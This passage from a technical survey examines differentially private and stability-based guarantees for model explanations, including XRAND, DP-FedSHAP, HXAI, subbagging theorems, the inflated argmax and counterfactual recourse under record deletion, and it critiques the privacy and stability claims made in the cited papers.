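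Otherwise, the algorithm looks for a past explanation that already fits the new input well and starts from it, which usually saves steps. It chooses at random, strongly favouring those with a small gradient, so that the choice itself is private. It then uses the exact length of the chosen explanation's gradient to set the noise and the number of steps. It computes this length from the reference data without adding noise, and the privacy proof doesn't account for that.

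In tests with at most 300 steps per query, the algorithm needed an average of 121 steps for census records and 149 for reviews. A variant that also stops when the noise outweighs the gradient needed 43 for census records and 28 for reviews. The first 100 or so queries used most of the privacy budget.

When the privacy budget runs out, the lender can still produce explanations without the reference data. It treats the inputs already explained as a new reference dataset and uses their private explanations to estimate the model's outputs. New explanations only post-process the private ones, so they use no more of the privacy budget, though in the experiments they fitted the model less well.

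The savings were smaller for inputs from sparse regions of the data, because fewer past explanations were useful for them. Patel and colleagues warn that minority groups may therefore get worse explanations or weaker privacy. Overfitted models also use more of the privacy budget. An overfitted forest needed the full calculation for 87 of 500 queries, compared with 58 for a forest that generalized better.

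### Reference data are not training data

The guarantees so far protect the reference dataset. They compare two explanations of the same trained model, one computed with a certain reference record and one without it. A past borrower might ask what would change if the lender had never used their loan. Answering that requires a comparison in which the model changes too.

Patel and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.1 that, for an arbitrary training algorithm, an explanation that is (ε, δ)-private for m reference records is only (O(mε), δ)-private for the training data. Removing one reference record changes one term of the gradient, but removing one training record changes the model, which could change its output for all m reference records. The gradient can then move by 2c instead of c/m, or 2m times as far, while the noise stays the same.

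For the census data, m is about 1.5 million, so an explanation with ε = 0.1 for the reference data has an ε on the order of 150,000 for the training data. The factor e^150,000 has about 65,000 digits, so the guarantee permits practically any change in the probability of an explanation. The lender could truthfully publish the figure 0.1 without proving anything about how one past loan affects the explanation through the model.

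A better proof cannot remove the factor m in general. Patel and colleagues give the example of a training algorithm that checks whether the training data contains one particular record. If it does, the model outputs +1 for every input, and otherwise −1. The model gives all of the many reference records the same output, so the noise hardly hides the answer, and any explanation that describes this model well reveals whether the record was in the training data.

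Using a smaller reference dataset doesn't solve the problem. Lowering mε strengthens the guarantee for the training data but worsens the explanation, whose quality depends on √d · log(m)/(mε). With 20 features, √d is about 4.5, so a useful explanation needs mε well above 4.5, which makes ε for the training data too large to guarantee much.

The example is extreme, and a stable training algorithm does far better. In the lender's logistic regression, replacing one loan changes any predicted probability by at most 0.0005. This is a quarter of the 0.002 limit on the change in the weights, because the slope of the logistic curve never exceeds one quarter. The gradient therefore changes by at most 0.0005c. With 100,000 reference records, this is 50 times its sensitivity to one reference record, compared with 200,000 times in the extreme example. An explanation with ε = 0.01 for the reference data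 would have an ε of about 0.5 for the training data. This would still require considerable noise, and adding noise to the weights would be more efficient.

The method is more useful when the model is already private but the lender wants to use real loans as reference data. If the model has privacy parameter ε₁ and the explanations together have ε₂ for the reference data, a loan in both the training and reference data has ε₁ + ε₂ by composition. Theorem 5.1 also shows that the noise in the explanation slightly improves a private model's δ, but with the census figures the improvement is less than one part in 10^3,000.

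Patel and colleagues tried this combination on neural networks trained with ε₁ of 0.5, 2 and 10, generating explanations with ε = 0.1 each. The networks classified 52%, 74% and 81% of film reviews correctly, compared with 83.6% without privacy. Explanations of the most private network differed most from those of the non-private one. For one face that every network wrongly classified as happy, the most private network's explanation scattered importance at random, while those of the less private networks gave weight to pixels around the lips. The most private networks did little better than guessing, so they had learned little that an explanation could reveal. Their explanations also fitted them less well, because a linear function can't closely approximate a model whose outputs vary erratically near the input.

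### Noise that hides differences between explanations

Local differential privacy requires a method's output to have almost the same distribution for any two inputs, not only for neighbouring datasets. Applying it to a finished explanation also protects the training data, because removing a loan can only change one possible explanation into another. But covering every pair of possible explanations means a sensitivity of 2, which requires noise of about 19 per feature in the loan example, so systems that add much less noise must give a weaker guarantee.

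*XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) is an early system of this kind, designed to stop a particular attack. A company offers a malware detector that returns SHAP explanations, and trains it partly on files that users submit. An attacker adds up the explanations of many files to find the features that most strongly suggest a file is harmless. The attacker then submits harmless files that contain a chosen combination of these features, so that the retrained detector will let through malware with the same combination.

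XRAND hides which features rank highest. It adds up each feature's SHAP values over the company's own data and ranks the features by their totals. Each of the top k features then either keeps its place or swaps with one of the next 50 or so, with swaps less likely when ε is large. Swaps that reduce the explanations' accuracy less are more likely. Finally, XRAND adjusts each user's explanation to match the new order, changing as little as possible.

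For a detector made of decision trees, an attacker who supplied 1% of the training data succeeded 77.8% of the time without the defence and 10.2% of the time with it at ε = 1. Nguyen and colleagues also tested how faithful the explanations were by erasing the top 20% of features and measuring how much the prediction changed. The altered explanations did about as well as the originals.

The explanations remained faithful because XRAND changed so little. In one of the paper's examples, fewer than 10 of the 2,351 SHAP values differ noticeably from the originals. XRAND keeps the exact SHAP values for features outside the swaps. These values can change when the company removes a training record, so an attacker can still use them for membership inference. The value of ε describes how well XRAND hides the order of the top features, but it doesn't limit the influence of a training record.

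Manna and Sett add Laplace noise to the heatmaps of their non-private X-ray classifier. They call two heatmaps neighbours if at most n pixels differ, and average the pixels in b × b blocks. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, so the sensitivity is 255n/b². With their preferred values, n = 16 and b = 14, it is about 21. The results became useful to physicians at ε = 4 and above. Structural similarity between the noisy and original heatmaps, which is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.43 to 0.56 across diseases and explanation methods.

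Removing one X-ray from the training data can change every pixel of a heatmap, but an ε of 4 covers a change to only 16 pixels. A 224 × 224 heatmap has 50,176 pixels, or 3,136 groups of 16, so by group privacy ε becomes 12,544 for the whole image. The noise hides small local details of a heatmap but does not usefully protect the patients in the training data.

Noise on explanations can also be used more directly, to hide facts about the person asking. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on attacks that infer a sensitive attribute from an explanation. Adding noise to finished attributions reduced the attacks' success by up to 49%, bringing it closer to guessing. With integrated gradients, training the model with differential privacy reduced it by at most 2.15%. This difference is expected, because private training protects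 the training records, not the input being explained, such as a loan application.

The same experiments also tested noise that wasn't calibrated to any privacy parameter. For integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, this noise worked better than calibrated noise in 63% of cases, so a failed attack is poor evidence that the noise provides a privacy guarantee.

### DP-FedSHAP and the ranking of fraud indicators

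Two systems from 2026 add noise to SHAP values when several parties hold the data. Gul and Homayounvala (2026), in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, simulate three banks that train a fraud detector together without sharing their transactions. Their method, DP-FedSHAP, caps the length of every SHAP vector at C and adds Laplace noise with a stated ε of 1.2. They say the guarantee protects each bank's entire contribution.

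Their description suggests they use C as the sensitivity, but two vectors of length C can be 2C apart. The absolute changes across 40 features can then add up to 12.6C. Noise of scale C/1.2 therefore gives an ε of about 15 for one explanation, and each further explanation adds to the total.

Eight of the top ten features stayed in the top ten after the noise was added, and the rank correlation over all the features was 0.793. These figures probably describe averages over many transactions, because the noise on each feature of a single transaction would have a standard deviation of about 1.2C. That is larger than the whole SHAP vector can be, so hardly any of the ranking would remain. An auditor could use the averages to see which features generally indicate fraud, but a customer who asks about one blocked payment would learn little from its noisy explanation.

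Gul and Homayounvala also tried adding the noise to the model, at the values at the ends of the trees' branches, with the same C and stated ε. The detector's score fell from 0.899 to 0.504, where guessing scores about 0.5. They conclude that the noise should be added to the explanations. However, the two versions don't offer equal protection. A properly private model would cover every explanation at once, though this one would not qualify, because its branches still use exact thresholds chosen from the data.

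The ruined detector's top ten features still included seven of the original ten. If a model that guesses can score 70% on this measure, DP-FedSHAP's 80% isn't strong evidence that its explanations are useful.

The privacy test is also weak. A membership inference attack was right 61.7% of the time on the SHAP values of a model trained on pooled data, 51.6% on those of the jointly trained model, and 49.8% after DP-FedSHAP added noise. The last two figures come from 1,200 test cases, where the standard error for random guessing is about 1.4 percentage points. Even without noise, the attack on the jointly trained model was indistinguishable from guessing, so the experiment can't show that the noise made a difference.

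### HXAI and the sum over households

*HXAI* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to totals, where it causes less distortion. A grid operator wants to know which appliances drive demand in a neighbourhood. Each household trains its own model on its own electricity readings, computes SHAP values for every appliance, and adds them up over time. It keeps the exact explanation and shares only the sum, with Laplace noise added. The operator adds up the noisy sums from all the households.

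The separate noises partly cancel when the households' explanations are added together. With H similar households, the true total grows in proportion to H, but the standard deviation of the noise grows only with √H. Relative to the total, the noise for 50 households is about one-seventh of what it is for one. In comparisons at ε of about 1, the noise reversed signs and scrambled the order of features in explanations of individual parts of the data, but the most important features kept their ranks in the total.

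How much the noise changes the ranking depends on the data. The table shows the best results on two public datasets, over values of ε from 0.1 to 20. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

| Dataset | Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | HXAI | 0.9999 | 0.9991 |
| Appliances | Noise added once to the total | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Household power | HXAI | 0.9908 | 0.4162 |
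| Household power | Noise added once to the total | 0.74 | 0.17 |

On the household power data, HXAI kept the direction of the vector almost perfectly but lost much of the order of the features. This can happen when a few features account for most of the vector's length and the rest have similar values. An operator could rely on the leading features but not on the full ranking.

The comparison with noise added once is surprising because, for equal protection, adding noise once to the total should give a smaller error than adding it separately to every part. The two methods were probably not calibrated to the same guarantee.

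HXAI also limits repeated questions. Each query uses up part of a household's privacy budget, and detailed queries use more than general ones. Once the budget is gone, the household refuses to answer. Households can negotiate the budget in return for benefits such as lower tariffs. In one simulation, a household started at ε = 0.16, which made its explanation too noisy to be useful, and settled at 6.73. At that level, the guarantee still allows the change it covers to move the expected value of a score between 0 and 1 by up to 0.998.

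The guarantee covers a change to one time step in a household's readings, not the household's whole record. It also depends on the assumption that such a change moves the sum of SHAP values by no more than a fixed amount. This is reasonable if the household's model stays the same, because only one term of the sum changes. But the household trains its model on the same readings, so changing one reading could alter the model and therefore every term. The sensitivity could then be up to 100 times as large in the simulation, which has 100 time steps. To rule this out, Sengupta and colleagues would need to prove that the households' models are stable.

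## Averaging explanations over models trained on parts of the data

A lender that uses a neural network or a forest of decision trees usually can't prove that its training algorithm is stable. It can still build a stable pipeline around the algorithm by training many models on random parts of the data and averaging their explanations. The proof of stability then comes from the sampling, so it works for any algorithm. Statisticians call the usual version subbagging:

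1. Draw a random sample of m of the n loans, without replacement.
2. Train a model on the sample and compute the attribution of income for the applicant.
3. Repeat this B times with fresh samples, and average the B attributions.

### A guarantee for any algorithm

Let p = m/n be the share of the loans in each sample. Suppose that B is unlimited, so that every possible sample contributes to the average, and that each model's attribution lies in a range of length 1. Soloff and colleagues prove in their Theorem 8 that the average is then average-case stable with (τ, α) whenever

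ατ² ≥ p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p))

For a longer range, τ grows in proportion. The theorem assumes nothing else about the algorithm, the loans or the applicant.

With 100,000 loans, p = 1/2 and α = 0.05, the smallest τ is 0.0071, or 0.7% of the range. Attributions in the loan example run from −1 to 1, so τ corresponds to a change of 0.014. For any applicant, leaving out any one of at least 95,000 of the loans would change the averaged attribution of income by at most 0.014.

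The proof uses the fact that a random sample without loan i is also a random sample of the other 99,999 loans. Removing loan i from the data therefore changes the average in the same way as discarding every model trained on it. The average changes only if the attributions from those models differ from the attributions from the rest.

Any such difference adds to the variance of the attributions across models. If removing loan i moves the average by t, the presence or absence of that loan accounts for t²(1 − p)/p of the variance. When each loan enters each sample independently, these contributions add up, and their total can't exceed the whole variance, which is at most 1/4 for numbers in a range of length 1. With p = 1/2, a loan that moves the average by 0.0071 accounts for 0.00005 of the variance, so at most 0.25/0.00005 = 5,000 loans can move it that far. (In samples of a fixed size, the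 presence of one loan makes the others slightly less likely, which changes n to n − 1 in the theorem.)

Soloff and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be made much tighter. In their counterexample, adapted to this case, an algorithm marks 5,001 of the loans and returns 1 if a sample contains more marked loans than expected, and 0 otherwise. Each marked loan then moves the average by about 0.55% of the range, close to the 0.71% that the theorem allows.

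### What happens with 1,000 models

Nobody can train a model on every possible sample. When the lender averages over B models instead, Soloff and colleagues add √((2/B) · ln(4/α′)) to τ and α′ to α, where the lender can choose any α′ above zero. With 1,000 models and α′ = 0.05, the term added to τ is about 9% of the range, compared with 0.7% for the original τ. The theorem requires about 175,000 models to bring the total down to twice the original τ, with α doubled to 0.1. Training them at half a minute each would take 61 days, nearly as long as retraining without each loan in turn.

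The extra term covers the case where the models disagree as much as the range permits. If they agree more closely, the lender can use another theorem by Soloff and colleagues, which replaces the range with twice the standard deviation of the attributions across models. If income's attribution had a standard deviation of 0.05, τ would fall from 0.014 to 0.0007 in the limit. Accounting for the sampling variance of two independent sets of 1,000 models raises it to 0.010. This guarantee applies only to the lender's current data, because another dataset could have a larger standard deviation.

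Averaging models trained on random parts of the data can make a stable algorithm less stable, because the sampling adds noise. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, trained classifiers to infer the cause of a death from an interview with the family. They used data on 6,115 deaths, averaged 500 models that were each trained on half the data, and counted how often removing one training record changed the predicted cause. Averaging made the unstable classifiers much more stable but the stable ones slightly less so. For one decision tree, the rate of changed predictions rose from 0.2% to 1.3%.

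With a naive Bayes classifier, predictions changed about as often when Edelhertz and colleagues only redrew the samples as when they also removed a record, so the noise came from the sampling. Using more models did not stabilize the prediction for the most ambiguous case, which changed in 98.0% of comparisons with 500 models and 98.5% with 2,500. Even a little noise can reverse a near-tie.

Averaging did help the same decision tree when a bootstrap sample replaced the whole training set, reducing the rate from 31.7% to 12.5%. A lender should therefore measure how stable its algorithm already is, and under which kind of change, before it trains hundreds of models.

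If the lender keeps the same seed, it can avoid much of the noise. It flips a coin in advance for each pair of loan and model, and includes the loan in that model's sample only on heads. Removing a loan then leaves about half the models unchanged and removes one record from the sample of each of the others. If losing one record hardly changes a model, the average will hardly change either. Theorem 8 also covers this kind of sampling.

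### From one attribution to all twenty

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Stability via resampling*, extend the theorem to whole vectors, so the lender can certify all 20 attributions at once. If all possible vectors lie within a distance R of some central point, the average is stable whenever

ατ² ≥ R²p / ((n − 1)(1 − p))

The number of features doesn't appear in the condition. The lender's vectors have length at most 1, so R is 1 and τ is again 0.014. This τ now applies to all 20 attributions together, with a single set of exempt loans.

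The theorem measures change by Euclidean distance. If the lender shows each feature's percentage of the total, half the sum of the absolute changes is easier to interpret. Converting the theorem's bound shows that this measure is at most 3.1 percentage points for 20 features. Soloff and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but its constants make it weaker than the converted bound until there are about 120 features.

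One test uses a well-known economic study, which estimated what German reunification cost West Germany by comparing it with a weighted mixture of other countries. The United States had a weight of 22% in the mixture and Denmark had none, yet removing Denmark from the data reduced the weight of the United States to zero. Subbagging made the weights more stable. The theorem guarantees little here, because the study has only 16 countries. With p = 1/2 and α = 0.05, τ is 1.1, which is not far below 1.41, the largest possible distance between two sets of weights.

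### When the average explanation explains the average model

Suppose the lender also averages the outputs of its B models and uses the result to make decisions. An explanation method φ is linear in the model if

φ((f₁ + … + f_B)/B, x) = (φ(f₁, x) + … + φ(f_B, x))/B

With a linear method, the averaged explanation equals the explanation of the averaged model. The gradient is linear because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. SHAP with a fixed background is linear because each attribution is a weighted sum of model outputs, with weights that don't depend on the model. LIME's coefficients come from a least-squares fit, so they are also weighted sums of model outputs. LIME is therefore linear if every model receives the same artificial inputs, the bins stay fixed and the final fit keeps all the features.

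The equality can fail in several ways:

- The lender removes the signs. If income contributes 0.2 in one model and −0.2 in another, its average absolute attribution is 0.2, but the averaged model ignores income.
- The lender explains scores but averages probabilities. Two logistic regressions with scores of 0 and 4 give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. The average score of 2 corresponds to 0.88, so averaged score attributions describe a different model.
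- SHAP takes its background from each model's own sample, so the averaged model has no single background.
- The method looks inside the network, as Grad-CAM does. Separately trained networks have no internal layers in common.
- The explanation is a counterfactual. If one model requires a smaller loan and another a higher income, half of each change may satisfy neither.

Shrinking long attribution vectors to length 1 also breaks the equality. The lender has to shrink each model's vector before averaging, because the theorem requires a bound on every model's output. Shrinking has no effect for an applicant whose vectors are all shorter than 1.

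When the models are linear, averaging their scores gives one linear model with the average weights, which takes no more computation to run than any one of them. With neural networks, the lender has to run all B models for each applicant. Using a single network for decisions would take less computation, but the averaged explanations wouldn't describe that network.

### One loan can still change its own explanation

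Averaging gives a much weaker guarantee when it must hold for every loan. Removing loan i changes the average by p times the difference between the average attribution from models trained with the loan and the average from models trained without it. That difference can't exceed the range, so subbagging with unlimited models is always worst-case stable with τ equal to p times the range. With p = 1/2, this allows a change of half the range.

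Soloff and colleagues prove in their Theorem 14 that no smaller τ works for every algorithm. Their example is an algorithm that memorises its data and returns 1 if the applicant's record is in the sample and 0 otherwise, much like the earlier method that searched for a copy of the application. For a past borrower, half the models return 1, so the average is 1/2. It falls to 0 when the lender removes that borrower's loan.

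The table shows both guarantees for the lender's data, with α = 0.05 and unlimited models. The last two columns give τ as a percentage of the range.

| Share p | Loans per model | τ for at least 95% of loans | τ for every loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90,000 | 2.1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.71% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.24% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.07% | 1% |

Smaller samples strengthen both guarantees, but each model learns from less data. Small samples may not be necessary in practice. Edelhertz and colleagues found that one neural network was about as stable with 95% of the data in each sample as with 50%, although the theorem's bound on ατ² is 19 times larger at 95%.

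### Disjoint blocks

The lender can get a useful worst-case guarantee with a manageable number of models by dividing its loans into 100 separate blocks of about 1,000 and training one model on each. Each loan then affects only one model, so removing it moves the average explanation by at most 1% of the range. This bound holds for every loan, and the average has no sampling noise. If training time grows in proportion to the number of records, training all 100 models takes about as long as training one model on the full data.

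The lender must assign each loan to a block using only that loan's own data, for example by applying a fixed hash function to its reference number. If the lender instead cut the file into consecutive groups of 1,000, removing the first loan would push one loan across every boundary and change all 100 models. Replacing a loan can affect two blocks, because the new loan may belong to a different block from the old one, which raises the limit to 2%. Someone who plants k loans can move the average by at most k%.

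The disadvantage is that each model is trained on only 1,000 loans. Averaging cancels the random errors of the individual models, but not errors they all share. If a cause of default appears in one loan out of 1,000, a typical block has one example of it, and probably none of the models will learn it, so the averaged explanation will leave it out.

Because the 1% limit covers every loan, the lender can also make the average private by adding noise, a method known as subsample and aggregate. With 100 blocks, removing a loan moves the attribution vector by at most 2/100 = 0.02. At the loan example's ε and δ, one explanation needs Gaussian noise of 0.02 × 4.84 / 0.5, or about 0.19 per feature, compared with 19 without a stability proof. Noise of 0.19 would still obscure most attributions. With 1,000 blocks of 100 loans, the noise falls to 0.019, the same as for the regularized logistic regression,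 but a model trained on 100 loans may not be worth explaining. Subbagging with p = 1/2 would need noise of about 9.7 because one loan could move the vector by 1.

Noise distorts the explanation less if the applicant needs only the main reason. Each of the 100 models votes for the feature with the largest attribution, and the lender adds noise to the vote counts. Removing a loan can move one vote between features, which changes the counts by 2 in total, so Laplace noise of scale 2/0.5 = 4 is enough for ε = 0.5. If income has 60 votes and debt ratio has 25, the noise reverses their order only about 0.04% of the time. As with other noisy explanations, each further applicant uses up another 0.5 of ε.

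### Choosing features or graphs

Some explanations are choices, such as a list of relevant features or a graph of which variables affect each other. The lender can't average these, but it can count how often each one is chosen across the samples. If the top two are nearly tied, changing one training example can still change which is chosen most often.

A common remedy, stability selection, keeps every feature used by at least a chosen share of the models trained on samples of the data. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (Adrian, Soloff and Willett, 2025) gives an example of how it can mislead. In loan terms, suppose the outcome depends on income and debt, and the data contain two nearly identical measures of income and three of debt. Each model uses one measure of each kind, and all six combinations are equally common. Each income measure then appears in half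 the models and each debt measure in a third. With a threshold of 0.3, stability selection returns all five features, a combination that no model used. At 0.4, it returns both income measures and no debt measure.

The inflated argmax, the rule for near-ties described earlier, returns whole candidates instead. Let w be a vector with one score for each candidate, such as its share of the votes. Candidate j belongs to the inflated argmax of width τ if some vector v satisfies both of these conditions:

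‖w − v‖ < τ

v_j ≥ v_l + τ/√2 for every other candidate l

The inflated argmax includes j if a shift of less than τ in the scores could give j the highest score by a clear margin. In the example above, a wide enough inflated argmax returns all six combinations, so the explanation becomes "one measure of income and one of debt".

If two candidates are far ahead of the rest, the rule returns both when their scores differ by less than τ/√2, and otherwise only the leader. Shifting the scores by less than τ can't change the answer from "income" alone to "debt ratio" alone. For that to happen, the gap would have to go from at least τ/√2 in favor of income to at least τ/√2 in favor of debt ratio, a total change of at least √2·τ, and a shift of less than τ changes the gap by less than that. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* proves that, for any number of candidates, two score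 vectors less than τ apart give answers with at least one candidate in common.

Adrian and colleagues combine this rule with subbagging. For M candidates and B samples, their Theorem 1 guarantees that removing a record gives an answer with no candidate in common with the original for at most a share α of the records, where

α = (1/τ²) · (1 − 1/M) · ( p/((n − 1)(1 − p)) + 16e²/B )

The user chooses α and solves for the width. The number of candidates hardly matters, since 1 − 1/M lies between 1/2 and 1.

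Consider a lender that takes votes on the top feature from 1,000 models with p = 1/2. Setting α = 0.05 gives a width of 1.5, and at that width the rule always returns all 20 features. The constant 16e², about 118, is larger than necessary here. If the lender draws the samples for the two datasets independently, their variances add, so a constant of 2 is enough and the width falls to 0.20. When income and debt ratio are far ahead of the other features, the rule then returns income alone if it leads debt ratio by more than 14 percentage points of the vote.

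### The protein experiment

Adrian and colleagues tested the method on measurements of 11 proteins in 759 cells. The graphical lasso, a standard statistical method, connects two proteins in a graph if their levels are related after accounting for the other nine. The researchers removed each cell in turn and checked whether the new answer had any graph in common with the original. The subsampling methods drew 10,000 subsamples of 700 cells each.

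| Method | Removals that left no graph in common | Graphs returned on average |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical lasso on all cells | 45.3% | 1 |
| Most frequent graph across subsamples | 11.2% | 1 |
| Stability selection with threshold 0.5 | 1.3% | 1 |
| Two most frequent graphs | 0.8% | 2 |
| Inflated argmax with width 0.02 | 0.8% | 1.58 |

The most frequent graph ranked first in 9.31% of the subsamples, and the second most frequent in 8.54%. The two differed in a single connection, so a biologist could design an experiment to test it. An explanation showing only the most frequent graph would have hidden the doubt about this connection.

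The experiment doesn't show that the inflated argmax is better than stability selection. The difference between 1.3% and 0.8% is about four cells, and an answer with several graphs has more chances to overlap. Adrian and colleagues also chose the width of 0.02 to match the result of returning the two most frequent graphs.

The theorem doesn't certify the observed stability either. With n = 759, p = 700/759, B = 10,000 and τ = 0.02, it gives

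α = 2,500 × (0.0157 + 0.0118) ≈ 69

Since α is a share of the cells, any value above 1 guarantees nothing. Even with unlimited subsamples, α would still be 39. To certify α = 0.05 with these subsamples, the width would have to be 0.74, and the inflated argmax would then return every possible graph on 11 proteins, about 36 quadrillion. The result of 0.8% is a measurement on one dataset. A useful certificate would require many more cells, smaller subsamples or both.

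### Lists and full rankings

To list the top k features, Liang and colleagues keep the first k − 1 and apply the inflated argmax to the rest. Applied to the subbagged attribution vector, for which τ is 0.014 with unlimited models, this rule adds a feature beyond the kth only if its attribution is within 0.01 of the kth feature's. They prove that the rule returns exactly k items at least as often as any comparable rule with the same guarantee.

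They tested it by listing the 20 best-rated of 17,770 films, using the ratings of 1,000 viewers at a time. Removing one viewer changed the ordinary list 12% of the time on average and 85% of the time in the worst of 100 trials. The inflated list had 21.2 films on average, and the lists before and after a removal shared fewer than 20 films only 0.9% of the time on average and 3.8% in the worst trial. The average Jaccard index between lists rose only from 0.988 to 0.991, because the ordinary lists already shared nearly all their films and differed mainly in near-ties around twentieth place.

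A full ranking can have a near-tie at any position, so Liang and colleagues return a set of possible rankings. They build each ranking from the top, choosing each item from the inflated argmax of the remaining items. If the scores are average-case stable with (τ, α), then for all but a fraction α of the records, the sets computed with and without that record have at least one ranking in common.

They applied this to feature importance in simulated datasets of 50 records and five features, ranking the features by the size of their regression coefficients. Removing a record changed the ordinary ranking 17.6% of the time. With a width of 0.05, the sets of rankings produced with and without the record had no ranking in common 1.6% of the time, and each set contained 1.76 rankings on average. An applicant could read a set of two rankings as "income first, then debt ratio and savings in either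 order".

### Ensembles without a certificate for explanations

Edelhertz and colleagues tried to stabilize predictions with an ensemble built from the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose error on the data is close to the lowest possible. Every model in the ensemble is trained on all the data, so none is weaker for having been trained on only part of it. When they removed groups of records from a dataset of 7,844 applicants for home equity loans, both this ensemble and subbagging reduced the average share of predictions that changed from 4.1% to 0.5%. The Rashomon ensemble works only if the near-optimal models disagree enough, and so far it is practical mainly for small decision trees.

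An earlier proposal, *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021), trains models that differ in their random seed or in which single record is missing from the training data. The ensemble returns its models' most common prediction only if a statistical test rules out a tie between the two leading predictions, and otherwise abstains. With a test at the 5% significance level, the chance of returning a prediction other than the one most common among all such models is at most 5%.

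On seven datasets, no two selective ensembles gave conflicting predictions. Ensembles of five models avoided conflicts only because they always abstained. Even if models were equally likely to predict either class, five would all agree 6.25% of the time, which is too often for a unanimous vote to justify a prediction. With ten models whose training data differed by one missing record, the ensembles abstained on 15% of cases in a small German credit dataset and on 2% to 4% in the others.

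The guarantee doesn't extend to explanations. Black and colleagues prove that two models can give the same prediction for every input and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere. In their experiments, two models trained on the German credit data, each with a different record left out, shared on average only about half of their five most important features. Models trained the same way on a Taiwanese credit dataset shared 91%.

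Averaging the gradients of the ensemble's members roughly doubled the agreement between explanations on average, and explanations from larger ensembles agreed more. Abstaining increased agreement further when it happened often, as with the German data. But these ensembles decide by majority vote, while the average gradient explains the average score, so an applicant could receive stable reasons that don't quite match how the ensemble reached its decision.

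Their guarantee for predictions compares two ensembles drawn at random from the same collection of possible models, so it also doesn't certify anything about a given training record. If the lender deletes a loan from its data, nearly every model in the collection changes, and the theorem doesn't limit how much the most common prediction can change.

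## Counterfactual explanations that must survive the deletion of records

A small change in the model usually changes a feature attribution only a little, but it can make a counterfactual explanation worthless. The usual methods look for the smallest change to a loan application that would reverse the decision, so the application they suggest lies on the decision boundary, where the score only just reaches the threshold. A later model that scores it 0.001 lower will reject it, even if the applicant has spent a year paying off debt on the lender's advice. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, warn that a lender could lose its customers' trust and face questions of liability after such failures.

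The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data on grounds such as withdrawal of consent. It also entitles them to an explanation of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied.

Erasure affects explanations if the lender has to remove the record's influence on the model as well as the record itself. Machine unlearning is the study of ways to do this without retraining the model from scratch. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) traces the field to the right of erasure and warns that deleting one person's data can compromise the privacy of others.

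### The worst records to delete

Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, studied how much damage a few deletions can do. They trained a model, computed recourse for everyone with a low score, deleted some training records and retrained. They measured the damage in two ways:

outcome instability = |f(x̌) − f₋(x̌)|

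action instability = ‖x̌ − x̌₋‖

Here x̌ is the recourse from the original model f, and x̌₋ is the recourse from the retrained model f₋. If f gives only a yes or a no, the outcome instability is 1 when x̌ no longer works under f₋ and 0 otherwise. The action instability is the distance between x̌ and x̌₋.

Nobody can test every set of deletions, since 100,000 loans already form about five billion pairs. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a greedy search, which finds the most damaging single deletion, then the most damaging second one, and so on. They also used gradient descent on the weights of the records, with a penalty that kept the number of deletions small. For linear regression, an exact formula gives the effect of deleting record i on the model's weights:

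w − w₋ᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

X is the table of training inputs, rᵢ is the model's error on the record, and hᵢ measures how unusual the record's input is. Unusual records that the model fits badly therefore tend to matter most.

The main experiments used data on home equity loans and the grades of 21,790 law students. The models were linear regression and a kernel method that behaves like an extremely wide neural network. Anyone who scored below the median needed recourse, and the recourse failed if the retrained model scored the person's altered record below the median. Further tests covered logistic regression, support vector machines and ordinary neural networks, and added data on diabetes patients and criminal defendants.

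Pawelczyk and colleagues report that removing a few training records can invalidate up to 95% of recourses. They give the number of records as two in their abstract and one in their introduction, but in their results they report about five for linear models and nine for the kernel method. Even nine is very few, and one likely reason is that the recourse methods aimed for the median score itself, so a slight drop in everyone's score could invalidate most recourses at once.

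These results show that such recourse can't be guaranteed to survive a handful of deletions, but they don't show how often an ordinary deletion request would harm it. The search used the training data and the model to pick the most damaging records, and random deletions always did much less damage. The damage from real requests may fall in between, for example if borrowers who defaulted are more likely to ask for deletion and the model fits them badly.

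### When one random deletion is enough

Counterfactual explanations of neural networks can stop working even when the deleted record is chosen at random. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) removed one random record, retrained from the same starting parameters, and repeated this for 100 networks per dataset. The table shows how many of the closest counterfactuals stopped working, before and after the researchers applied a remedy called Stable Neighbor Search.

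| Dataset | Failures, closest counterfactual | Failures with the remedy | Average distance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 36% | 0% | 4.49, 6.23 |
| Taiwanese credit | 27% | 0% | 2.65, 4.68 |
| Home equity loans | 55% | 0% | 0.11, 1.71 |
| Seizures | 64% | 2% | 8.23, 9.60 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 48% | 0% | 0.06, 0.21 |
| Warfarin doses | 35% | 0% | 0.54, 0.90 |

The content of the deleted record may not explain all these failures. Changing only the random seed caused 30% to 77% of the counterfactuals to fail, and removing a record can also change the order of the remaining records during training. Either way, the applicant's counterfactual fails. Ordinary predictions are much less fragile. In the benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba, randomly deleting 1% to 10% of the training data changed 1.87% of test predictions on average.

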